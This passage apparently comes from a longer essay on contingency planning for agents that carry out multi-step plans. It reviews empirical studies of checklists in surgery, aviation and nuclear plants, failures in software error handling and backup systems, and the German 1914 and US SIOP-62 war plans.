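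### Surgical teams with and without checklists

Operating-room crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding are common in large hospitals but can be rare for any one doctor or nurse. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. Each team had crisis checklists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest.

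Teams missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. If a crisis called for ten such steps, and missing one didn't make missing another more likely, a team would complete all ten 54 per cent of the time with a checklist and 7 per cent without. Every team did better with the checklists, so a few weak teams can't explain the result.

The trial counted steps rather than patients who recovered, and it used crises for which medicine already has an established response. It shows how well a written response makes up for poor recall when that response is correct.

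Au's *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* cites an earlier experiment with a similar result in aviation. Crews practised an emergency descent, which pilots must make quickly when the cabin loses pressure. Those who read the checklist took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner, because some crews working from memory forgot to extend the speedbrake.

### Checklists that carry out their own steps

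Even a correct checklist takes time, which the Aloha and Swissair crews didn't have. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) tested a display that carries out part of the checklist itself. When the pilot presses a button, the software moves the switches whose position the aircraft can sense, and it hides steps that no longer apply. Pilots still carry out any step that is irreversible or that both of them must agree on.

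Twelve Boeing 737 pilots handled an electrical failure, which brought up 12 checklists, and a hydraulic leak, which had one main checklist. Six used an automated display, and the other six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, which leaves the switches to the pilot. With automation, the median time spent on checklists fell from 729 to 501 seconds for the electrical failure and from 322 to 187 seconds for the leak. Pilots with automation also decided where to land in about half the time. The two groups' ratings of their workload and situational awareness did not clearly differ.

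The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values for checklist time, 0.033 and 0.046, match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

After the electrical failure, the checklists required the pilots to land at the nearest suitable airport. The nearer airport offered only a satellite-based approach, which some airlines prohibit after such a failure. Nine of the 12 pilots chose this airport, and none of the 12 considered whether the approach was still allowed. Automation got them through the written steps faster, but neither display prompted them to check that the airport was suitable.

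### Choosing the wrong checklist

Pilots normally review their memory items, the urgent steps they must know by heart, before a scheduled check. Au wanted to know how they would do without notice. He told 16 Boeing 737 pilots that he was studying the aircraft's alerting system, seated each one in front of a poster of the cockpit, and described five emergencies. The pilots talked through what they would do and picked a checklist from their airline's handbook. One pilot guessed the real purpose, so Au left him out.

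One scenario was an engine surge, a disturbance of the airflow that causes loud bangs and a high exhaust temperature. Fourteen of the 15 pilots initially chose the wrong checklist. Those who worried most about the bangs tended to choose the checklist for fire and severe damage, while those who worried about the temperature turned to checklists for overheating. Across all five scenarios, Au counted 23 errors in choosing a checklist and attributed 20 to fixation on a single cue.

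In another scenario, an engine showed no oil pressure while the pilot was starting it on the ground. Four pilots opened the low oil pressure checklist instead of the one for abandoning the start. Two of them realised their mistake when they reached steps about balancing fuel and landing on one engine, which made no sense for a parked aircraft. Another pilot skipped the irrelevant steps until he found the one that shut the engine down. If several steps in a row don't apply, an executor has good reason to suspect that it is in the wrong branch.

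Some pilots added steps of their own, especially when both engines had failed. A few were willing to let the engines overheat during a restart, against the checklist's guidance, which could have damaged engines that had only lost power temporarily. But one pilot's addition, using the electric trim switches to stop a runaway stabiliser, had worked for him in a real incident.

Au had no comparison group of pilots who knew about the test. A verbal description also gives a pilot fewer cues than a cockpit does, so the error rates could well be different in flight. Pilots still seem likely to fixate on the most prominent symptom in flight, because handbooks name many checklists after symptoms.

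### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a more direct test in 2013. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airlines regularly train for: a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert report in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?* that the pilots handled the familiar versions well but had difficulty with the unexpected ones, where their actions and decisions varied widely.

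The faults were the same, so a lack of an approved response can't explain the difference. The pilots had practised responding to a known emergency much more than recognising an unannounced one.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, pointed out that Casner's team had not reported checking whether its pilots were surprised, and included such a check in their own experiment. They briefed 20 airline pilots on the standard recovery from a stall and had them practise it in a simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once after a warning and once by surprise. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

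To make the stall surprising, the researchers falsely told the pilots that they had moved on to an experiment about spatial disorientation. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked for a rating on a sickness scale mounted beside the throttles. Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 for the expected stall. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each of four criteria for a correct recovery.

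| Criterion | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| React adequately to stall warnings and avoid a second stall | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Overall, the pilots met 46 of a possible 80 criteria when they expected the stall and 20 when they did not. No pilot met more criteria in the surprise condition. Anxiety ratings hardly differed between the two conditions, which suggests that the pilots were slow to recognise the situation rather than frightened by it. One said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch".

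All 20 pilots still recovered safely. Surprise made them follow the procedure less closely, but the average loss of height rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet, and the distraction probably accounts for part of that increase. The pilots also had modest scores for the expected stall, so the short practice session hadn't made them proficient. With thorough training, surprise might affect how they follow the procedure less.

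### Nuclear crews whose procedures ran out

The pilots in these experiments had a suitable response available if they could recognise the problem. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined accidents that the approved procedures covered only in part. Crews at two American nuclear plants handled two versions of each of two accidents in training simulators, for 38 cases in total. They used the detailed emergency procedures that the industry had adopted after Three Mile Island.

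In one scenario, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and from there into another system outside the containment building. The plant had a procedure for leaks into the low-pressure system, but crews could enter it only from the step of the general leak procedure where they checked for radiation in the auxiliary building. The researchers timed the scenario so that radiation would appear after crews passed that step. Eight of the nine crews therefore had no approved route to the right procedure.

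The branch existed and its trigger was eventually met, but the crews had no instruction to check the trigger again. The database plan would have the same weakness if the agent looked for a damaged backup only during step 1. An approver should ask what the trigger is and how long the executor must keep watching for it.

Most crews found the leaks anyway. Five of the nine suspected early that the leak was unusual, because they saw too few signs of water inside the containment for the amount the reactor was losing. Seven crews noticed that a relief tank was filling, worked out what could be feeding it, and so found abnormal readings that no alarm or procedure step had pointed to. At least six consulted the plant's piping diagrams. Three opened the leak procedure without an approved route to it.

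One crew got caught in a loop. Pressure in the reactor was rising slightly, so the general leak procedure directed the crew to another procedure, which required them to switch off most of the charging pumps, which add water. The pressure then fell, and the crew had to go back to the start and switch the pumps on again. This could have continued indefinitely. The shift technical advisor, who supports the operators during an emergency, proposed leaving a pump off, and the crew agreed. The pressure would then be falling when they next reached the step that depended on pressure, and they would continue towards the procedure for cooling the plant down.

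They had, in effect, changed the reading so that the trigger would select the branch they wanted. A procedures expert later suggested that it would have been better to switch the pumps on as instructed and ignore the fork the second time. Both solutions required understanding what the procedures were for.

In the leak scenarios, the crews also had to keep following the approved procedure while they searched for the leak. In six crews, some members followed the procedure while others searched, and these crews reached the cooldown procedure after 33 minutes on average. Ten crews alternated between the two tasks and took 52 minutes. The researchers didn't assign these approaches, so the faster crews may have been more skilled.

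### When crews overruled a step

Some of the nuclear crews also made mistakes by relying on their own judgement, but in a different scenario crews used it sensibly. The steam generators lost their water supply, and crews restored it by an unusual route. The procedures then returned them to an earlier step, which required closing the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that got this far skipped it.

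Another step was to start the emergency cooling pumps because the reactor's pressure was low. All seven crews that reached it decided not to, reasoning that their own actions had cooled the reactor and lowered the pressure. Five were right. The other two needed the pumps because a leaking valve was also lowering the pressure. However, in one of these two crews, four of the five members were secretly helping the researchers.

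Explicit permission to use judgement didn't always help either. In a related scenario, a note allowed crews to start the pumps early if conditions "degraded". Most crews didn't realise that this left the decision to them, and waited for a numerical limit in a later step. An approver who wants the executor to use discretion should say so plainly and give examples of when to use it.

Roth and colleagues did not test comparison crews with better procedures or with none, so their study can't show how much the procedures helped. They also chose accidents that would expose gaps in the procedures, so the results show what crews do when they meet a gap, but not how often a real accident would expose one.

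### Training with more variety

The Dutch researchers who ran the stall experiment later tested whether training could prepare pilots for combinations of faults they had never practised. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Ten repeated the same few exercises and knew what would fail. The other ten knew that something would go wrong but often not what. Their type of failure changed every two runs, and the researchers also varied the wind, the timing and the side affected.

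All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine lost more than half its power and the rudder later became almost useless. They had practised both kinds of failure, but never together. None of the practice runs included a landing, although every pilot had landed with the rudder fixed in an earlier skills test. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

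The test relied on the fact that, at low speed, the controls can't counteract the roll caused by strong thrust on one side only. When their speed fell to the critical 80 knots, pilots with varied training had the working engine at an average of 19 per cent of full throttle, compared with 56 per cent for pilots with predictable training. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

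The groups did about equally well in another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings. Practice with engines and rudders had not covered anything like this. Varied training therefore seems to help with new combinations of familiar problems, but the experiment provides no good evidence that it helps with entirely unfamiliar ones. The pilots took the tests soon after practising and had no checklists, so the results are little help in judging how long the benefit lasts or whether varied training improves the use of written procedures.

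Landman (2023) reports a further experiment on stall training. One group brought on the stall themselves and felt it develop, while the other started from a paused simulation and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively, a benefit of having let the stall develop, which the procedure tells pilots never to do. Someone who practises only the correct response can be left with little experience of what the trigger looks like.

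### Small samples and prepared crews

Nine pilots landed safely in one group and two in the other, but with only ten pilots in each, the size of the difference is very uncertain. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 27 to 87 percentage points. Varied training probably helps, but an airline couldn't use the experiment to predict how many accidents it would prevent.

Volunteers may also be better than the average pilot. Haslbeck and colleagues recommend random selection because of an earlier experiment that some of them ran. An airline ordered additional, randomly chosen pilots to take part in it, and the original volunteers were among the best performers.

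People in a simulator also expect trouble. The nuclear crews faced their accidents during scheduled training, and Landman's pilots had been practising stalls minutes before the surprise. In real flying, pilots can go years without a serious emergency, so the experiments probably understate the effect of surprise. But the researchers also chose difficult scenarios and added distractions, which makes mistakes more common than in ordinary failures.

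These problems affect the error rates more than the comparisons between teams with and without a checklist, because both groups are ready for a crisis when they enter the simulator. The rates of missed steps in real operations could be well above 6 and 23 per cent, but it's hard to see why a checklist that fits the emergency would stop helping.

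## Studies of software failures: error handling that almost never runs

Programs contain thousands of contingency branches called *error handlers*, pieces of code that run only if some operation fails. The error triggers the handler, which is the response prepared in advance. A program that enters the wrong branch carries it out, whereas a pilot may notice that a checklist makes no sense for a parked aircraft. Software suits research on contingency branches because investigators can read the exact branch, replay the failure and search other programs for the same mistake.

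### A faulty handler in ten lines

In the database plan, the branch for a dropped connection at step 5 allows three tries. The agent must then delete the partial copy, leave the old server running and report. A programmer might write it like this in Python:

```python
def copy_table(name):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            new_server.write(name, old_server.read(name))
            return True
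        except ConnectionError:
            sleep(60)
    new_server.delete(name)
    send_report(name)
    return False
```

The fourth line copies the table. If the connection drops, the program waits a minute and tries again. After three failures it runs the eighth line, which deletes the partial copy from the new server. But the deletion needs the same connection, so it causes another connection error. Nothing catches that error, and the program crashes before it sends the approver the report, leaving the partial table in place.

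The code follows the approved wording, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. Using the code would be unlikely to reveal it either, because if one attempt in a hundred failed, independently of the others, the last three lines would run for only one table in a million.

Testing may not catch this problem. The usual test replaces the copying operation with a fake one that always returns a connection error. The real connection still works during the test, so the deletion succeeds and the test passes. In real use, when three attempts in a row fail, the cause is usually that the network is down, and then the deletion fails too. Sending the report first, by another route, would at least alert somebody to the failure.

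### What brought whole clusters down

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, looked at how often such mistakes cause serious outages. They studied five widely used systems that spread data or computation over many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They drew 198 failures at random from the developers' records of severe faults since 2010 and reproduced 73 of them by hand.

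Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92 per cent of these, the software signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly. The same happened in 25 per cent of the other failures.

| Mistake behind the catastrophic failure | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
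| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut everything down | 8% |
| The handler contained a "TODO" note | 2% |
| Another mistake that any test running the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| A complex mistake in the handler | 34% |
| No wrong error handling | 8% |

The top three rows, which Yuan and colleagues call trivial mistakes, add up to 35 per cent. In one MapReduce failure, a handler contained a log message and the word "TODO". When a rare restart triggered it, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes.

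The complex mistakes are more worrying for an approver, because the handlers looked sensible. A computer with faulty memory reported to HDFS that almost every block it read was corrupt. HDFS marked the good copies as corrupt without checking them, so everyone lost access to the data. For much the same reason, Apollo's controllers wanted two independent indications before an abort, since a single one could be wrong.

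In all but one case, the developers had anticipated the error and written code to check for it, but handled it incorrectly. Reviewers who checked only whether each foreseeable event had a branch would have approved nearly all of these programs.

The 92 per cent figure is partly a result of good design, because a cluster built to survive the loss of a machine will rarely go down completely unless its error handling also fails. The sample also leaves out every error that a handler dealt with correctly, so it can't show how often handlers fail. HBase alone supplied 21 of the 48 cases, and with so few cases the 95 per cent interval runs from about 80 to 97 per cent. An older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, attributed 36 per cent of high-impact failures to faulty recovery, which is still a large share for code that seldom runs.

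Most of the 198 failures took a combination of events, and the order usually mattered. But 90 per cent took no more than three events, some as ordinary as starting a service or writing a file. This is fairly good news for anyone checking a branching plan, since a reviewer can only hope to cover short combinations. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of the failures, and unit tests (small automatic tests of one part of a program) could reproduce 77 per cent.

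The researchers also wrote a checking tool, Aspirator, which looks for the three trivial mistakes. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems with 36,745 handlers, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own code. It takes less than 15 seconds per system on a laptop, and could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java.

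Some of this happens because developers face deadlines, and some because they don't know what an error means. One error handler in the cloud software CloudStack contained only the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

### Trying again

The handler in the ten-line example retries, which is a common response to failure and looks like the safest. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, examined 70 retry bugs in popular Java systems. In 25 cases the program retried errors it should not have, or failed to retry ones it should. Another 23 involved the delay between attempts or the limit on how many were allowed, and most of the remaining 22 involved what the failed attempt had left behind.

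Elasticsearch, a search engine, treated a user's cancellation of a job as a temporary error and never stopped trying to save the results. In HBase, an operation that failed while writing new files left some of them in place, and every retry failed because those files already existed. The database agent would have the same problem if a failed attempt left a partial table on the new server.

Nearly a tenth of the unit tests for these systems ran code that could retry, but retries almost never happened because networks rarely fail during a test.

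Retries that work well for one service can do harm when several services use them at once. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services in which three were failing 60 per cent of requests. Without retries, 55.4 per cent of requests succeeded. Only 41.5 per cent succeeded when each service followed the standard advice and made three retries with increasing, partly random delays. The retries took up places in the queues that new requests needed. A real system might do better or worse than the simulation.

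Layers of retries also multiply. Suppose the approver allowed the agent to retry copying a table at most three times, but the copying tool and the network library under it also retry three times each. Each layer makes four attempts, so while the server is down the agent can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to copy one table.

### Backups that fail together

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software tried to store a number larger than 32,767, the most that the space allotted to it could hold. The specified branch for any such error was to record it and shut down the processor so that the other unit could take over. But the backup ran identical software and had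 shut itself down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the rocket's nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The code that caused the error had been written for a contingency on earlier Ariane rockets. It let launch teams restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds, and they had used it once, in 1989. On Ariane 5 the code kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer served any purpose.

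Programmers had protected four of seven risky variables against this kind of error. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed the values could not get too large. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and nobody had tested the units with its trajectory.

According to the Inquiry Board, the decision to shut the processor down finally proved fatal. The designers had thought only of random hardware faults, which a backup handles very well. But like the three hydraulic systems on United 232, the two units could fail from a single cause, in this case a fault in the program both were running. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the units would no longer shut down on detecting a fault.

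Twenty-seven years later, the same thing happened to British air traffic control. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris on 28 August 2023. The route contained the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it. The system then disconnected itself to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself, so that both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

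NATS, the company that runs the service, had included the handling of duplicate codes in its requirements, but the supplier left that part out of the program. The recovery procedure then repeated the failure, because the queue that delivered flight plans removed a plan only after the system had processed it. Every time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. An on-call engineer drove to the site to restart the hardware, but that didn't help. More than four hours after the failure, NATS called the supplier, whose engineers had the plan moved aside within about 20 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

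Meanwhile, staff typed in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. There were no safety incidents, so the default action did protect safety, as intended.

NATS defended the shutdown by arguing that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel disagreed and thought the system should have been able to set the plan aside. The panel seems right, because one unreadable message among thousands is not a remote possibility. An approver who makes stopping the response in a branch should specify how much of the system has to stop.

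A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 followed a similar course, with a different recovery problem. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to the system that checks whether each request is allowed. It released the code region by region to catch faults early, but the code ran only if a certain kind of policy was present, so it never ran during the release. Then a policy with blank fields spread around the world within seconds. The new code had no handler for blank fields, so the system crashed in every region. According to Google's incident report, engineers rolled out a prepared off switch within 40 minutes. In one of the largest regions, however, the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Mehan and Saluja found the same omission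 in popular Python projects, where only one of 113 retry settings randomised its delay.

### What a yearly drill proves

If a branch fails with probability *p* each time it runs, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With any higher failure rate, *n* straight successes would have less than a 5 per cent chance. When *n* is fairly large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

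| Drills without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no use | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A company that has drilled its rollback once a year for ten years without a failure still can't rule out that the rollback fails one time in four. At that pace, it would need three centuries of successful drills to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent.

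Even this is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and run under the conditions of a real emergency. Running the same test on the same input 300 times counts as one trial. A drill from before the last software update may provide little evidence about the current version, and Ariane 4's successful flights provided no evidence about how the software would handle a number that only Ariane 5 could produce.

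The British system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this failure. The 3/*n* rule therefore puts the failure rate below one in five million plans. Because the system handled about 8,000 plans a day, its record was still compatible with a shutdown every 20 months.

### Causing failures on purpose

Some failures are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately, a technique called *fault injection*. Stoica and colleagues built a tool, Wasabi, that finds the places where a program might retry and then runs the program's existing tests while forcing errors there. One run forces a single error to check whether the program recovers cleanly, and another forces up to 100 to check whether it ever stops retrying. These tests exposed 42 real bugs in eight systems. A language model and a conventional code checker, which examined the code without running it, found 87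 bugs, 20 of which the tests had also found, so neither method could replace the other.

Combinations of faults are harder to cover, but testers can limit how many faults occur together, just as the database plan limits the number of surprises. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists a test of this kind by Zheng and colleagues that found 237 weaknesses in three months in an industrial application of 512 services.

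Fault injection can also miss failures, as Hadoop's developers' own injection tool missed the ones that Yuan and colleagues studied. Those researchers recommend working backwards from each handler to a test that reaches it. The database plan would need at least twenty such tests, and the one for step 5 would have to actually cut the connection, not just fake the error. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares injection methods on the cloud software OpenStack, also notes that delayed data corruption is harder to detect than crashes at start-up.

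Testing a branch on a live system is the most realistic option, but customers suffer if the branch fails. Testing on a copy is safer but leaves out the real load, which caused the trouble in Google's largest region.

### Using the backup every day, or not having one

In Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues that most fallback paths should not exist. By *fallback* he means getting the same result by a different method when the normal one fails. He gives the example of Amazon's website, which began to show delivery times for each product around 2001. The web servers read these from a cache, a fast temporary store, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, and so did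 Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times.

The company had added the cache because the database could not handle the traffic, so the fallback was bound to fail when it was most needed, even though it would have passed a test that switched off one server's cache.

Amazon prefers to make the normal path more reliable, deliver data before anyone needs it, or return an error and let the caller decide. When it can't avoid a second path, it runs both paths all the time and uses the results of both. If a service sends 1 per cent of a million daily requests through its second path, that path gets 10,000 trials a day. After one day without a failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.03 per cent. The drawback is having to build, run and maintain two full systems.

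Using the backups daily would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure or the 2023 failure of the British flight-plan system, because both backups ran the same program as the main system. Preventing such failures takes a backup with different software, which NATS has for radar and radio but considers too expensive for flight plans. NATS also estimated that enough extra staff to enter 80 per cent of the plans by hand would cost £10.75 million a year. The expense would be justified only if the staff prevented a failure like the one in 2023 every seven to nine years, and NATS expects that they would also make more errors.

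Amazon's argument is convincing for a website that can leave out a delivery time. It doesn't apply to a rocket, or to a database move just after step 8, when customers can't place orders and returning an error does little to help. But it does give approvers a reason to remove branches that nobody will ever exercise, and to ask for practice with the rest. The company needs the rollback at step 9. To practice for it, once the new server is receiving changes at step 6, engineers could switch the programs that only read data over to it and back again, one at a time, on a few quiet nights. With thirty programs, this would give thirty trials, though they would hardly be independent.

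## Historical cases: war plans with and without branches

A general staff carries out a mobilisation plan for real once, if ever, so the evidence on what happens when events depart from a war plan comes mostly from archives, memoirs and historians' arguments. Much of it concerns Germany's plan of 1914 and the American nuclear war plan of 1961.

### Branches, sequels and decision points

The US armed forces plan campaigns according to JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publications Planning Series*, call the keystone document for joint planning. Planners who follow it add branches to the basic plan, and sequels for victory, defeat and stalemate. They also identify decision points, which are times or places where they expect the commander to have to choose, and list the information the commander will need at each one so that someone is assigned to collect it.

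Suppose a division has to retake a port. It will drive up the coast road, cross a river by the only bridge at noon on day 3, and attack on day 6.

| Option | Trigger | Information needed | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch: build a floating bridge upstream | The bridge is down or too weak for tanks | Pictures of the bridge, state of the river banks | 6 a.m. on day 2 |
| Branch: stop and defend the hills south of the port | Enemy tanks leave their camp for the coast road | Position of those tanks | 8 hours after they set off |
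| Sequel: bring in relief ships | The port falls with usable docks | Condition of the docks | Day 4, to unload on day 7 |
| Sequel: surround the port and wait | The attack stalls | Losses, remaining ammunition | Evening of day 7 |

The deadlines come from working backwards. The bridging unit needs 30 hours to reach the river and build, so it has to leave by 6 a.m. on day 2. If the enemy blows up the bridge that evening, the trigger is very clear, but it comes too late for the branch to keep the division on schedule. The enemy tanks need 20 hours to reach the road and the division needs 12 to dig in, which leaves eight hours to notice the tanks and decide. The ships take three days to arrive, so the commander must send them two days before the attack, without knowing whether they will have a port to unload in.

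American planners also used to divide strategic plans into fixed phases. According to NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher, new doctrine dropped these phases because presidents and defence secretaries need to decide whether to escalate or de-escalate. Under the old model, they could come to expect that a plan, once started, would continue to the next phase. The best-known story of a plan continuing in this way comes from Berlin.

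### The Kaiser's request

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Russia would need longer to assemble its army, so the Germans planned to defeat France first. They allotted exactly six weeks for this, according to Sass (2014) in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. The plan required them to move about three million men by rail in roughly two weeks, on some 11,000 trains. Each train had its own slot, so a delay to one could hold up many others.

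On 1 August 1914, just after Kaiser Wilhelm II had ordered mobilisation, a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London suggesting that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. According to HistoryNet, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said the arrangements had taken a year to work out, and without them the army would arrive in the east as an armed mob with no supplies. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, who had commanded the Prussian armies in 1866 and 1870, would have given him a different answer.

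Wilhelm did get a halt at the Luxembourg border. It lasted until a telegram from King George V made clear that the offer had been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm then told Moltke to do as he liked, according to Historydraft's *World War 1*.

Moltke had not mentioned that the general staff used to have an eastern plan. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that draws here on Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), reports that the staff revised this plan every year until 1913 and then stopped. After the war Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway division, wrote a book to show that the railways could have coped. By Tuchman's account, he claimed he could have had four of the seven armies in the east by 15 August. Staab was defending his department's reputation and never had to prove his claim. But the main movement of troops to the frontiers did not begin until about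 6 August, so there were few trains to turn round on the evening of 1 August. Moltke's practical difficulty was that he had no current timetable for the east.

He also had reasons for not wanting one. In a memorandum of 29 July (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*), he had pressed the chancellor towards mobilisation and treated a two-front war as inevitable. If he was right about France, an army marching east would have left a mobilised enemy behind it. Historydraft reports that he warned Wilhelm of a disastrous French attack from the rear. With an up-to-date eastern plan, the army could have carried out Wilhelm's order, but Moltke would probably still have argued against it.

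A war plan built on railway timetables can contain branches. French planners had prepared two positions for their Fourth Army, one of them for a German advance through Luxembourg or Belgium. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, chose that position on 2 August 1914, as Robert Doughty describes in *Pyrrhic Victory* (2005). The army took up the position, but the French still suffered heavy defeats later that month.

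### Did the timetables cause the war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1963 that the First World War had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". He developed the idea in *War by Time-Table* (1969). In his account, no government had planned a general war. Each relied on mobilisation to frighten the others, and each general staff feared that a day's delay would lose the first battles. He considered Germany's plan the most dangerous because it went straight from mobilisation to invasion, so the army could not mobilise and then wait.

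Marc Trachtenberg disputed Taylor's explanation, which works only if the timetables took political leaders by surprise. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), he argued that political leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg ordered general mobilisation understanding that it would mean war. Other historians, following Fritz Fischer, hold that German leaders wanted a war or at least readily accepted one.

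The events of 1 August support Trachtenberg on the main point. Germany declared war on Russia that evening, so an eastern timetable would have changed where the fighting started without preventing it. Taylor's argument is stronger as a claim about the choices that remained after mobilisation. Once Wilhelm had ordered it, he could do little more than start or delay the one deployment his staff had prepared.

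Terence Zuber went further in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* (2002) and argued that Germany had never had a Schlieffen Plan. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, wrote a memorandum in 1905 and 1906 that described a huge sweep round Paris. Zuber pointed out that it used divisions that did not exist and argued that Schlieffen wrote it mainly to make the case for a bigger army. In his view, officers claimed after 1918 that the plan would have won the war so that they could blame Moltke for straying from it. Terence Holmes and others challenged his argument, and most specialists still think that Schlieffen and Moltke both intended a major advance through Belgium. The dispute is about what the armies were to do after they left their trains. It hardly affects the events of 1 August, because both sides accept that the deployment for 1914 sent most of the army west.

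### The first American nuclear war plan

The American nuclear plan that took effect in April 1961, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), combined the nuclear forces of the air force, navy and army in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan". Its planners reduced a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which they grouped around 1,060 aiming points.

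President Kennedy received a briefing on the plan that September. The text, published as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), lists 14 options. They differed in how long the forces had been preparing when the order came:

| Option | Preparation time | Bombers, missiles and other delivery systems ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,004, with 1,685 weapons |
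| 7 | 6 hours | 1,658 |
| 14 | 14 hours or more | 2,244, with 3,267 weapons |

*New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) notes that other documents give 16 options, the last after 28 hours. On either count, the numbered options gave the president no choice about whom to attack or for what purpose. The plan could start as retaliation or as a pre-emptive strike, and the president could spare targets in Eastern Europe other than air defences. Because commanders kept control over their forces until launch, he could also order them to leave out another category, such as cities. The chiefs warned him that this would involve "certain grave risks", since the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

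One of their reasons was technical. The first weapons were to destroy air defences at the edges of Soviet territory so that later bombers could fly through the gaps, bombing as they went. Planners had also timed the strikes so that American explosions would not destroy American aircraft. Leaving out some targets could therefore endanger crews on their way to others, and the chiefs had no quick way to rework the plan once the order had gone out. The twenty database rules failed in a similar way, because leaving out the archive at step 3 ruined the response at step 7.

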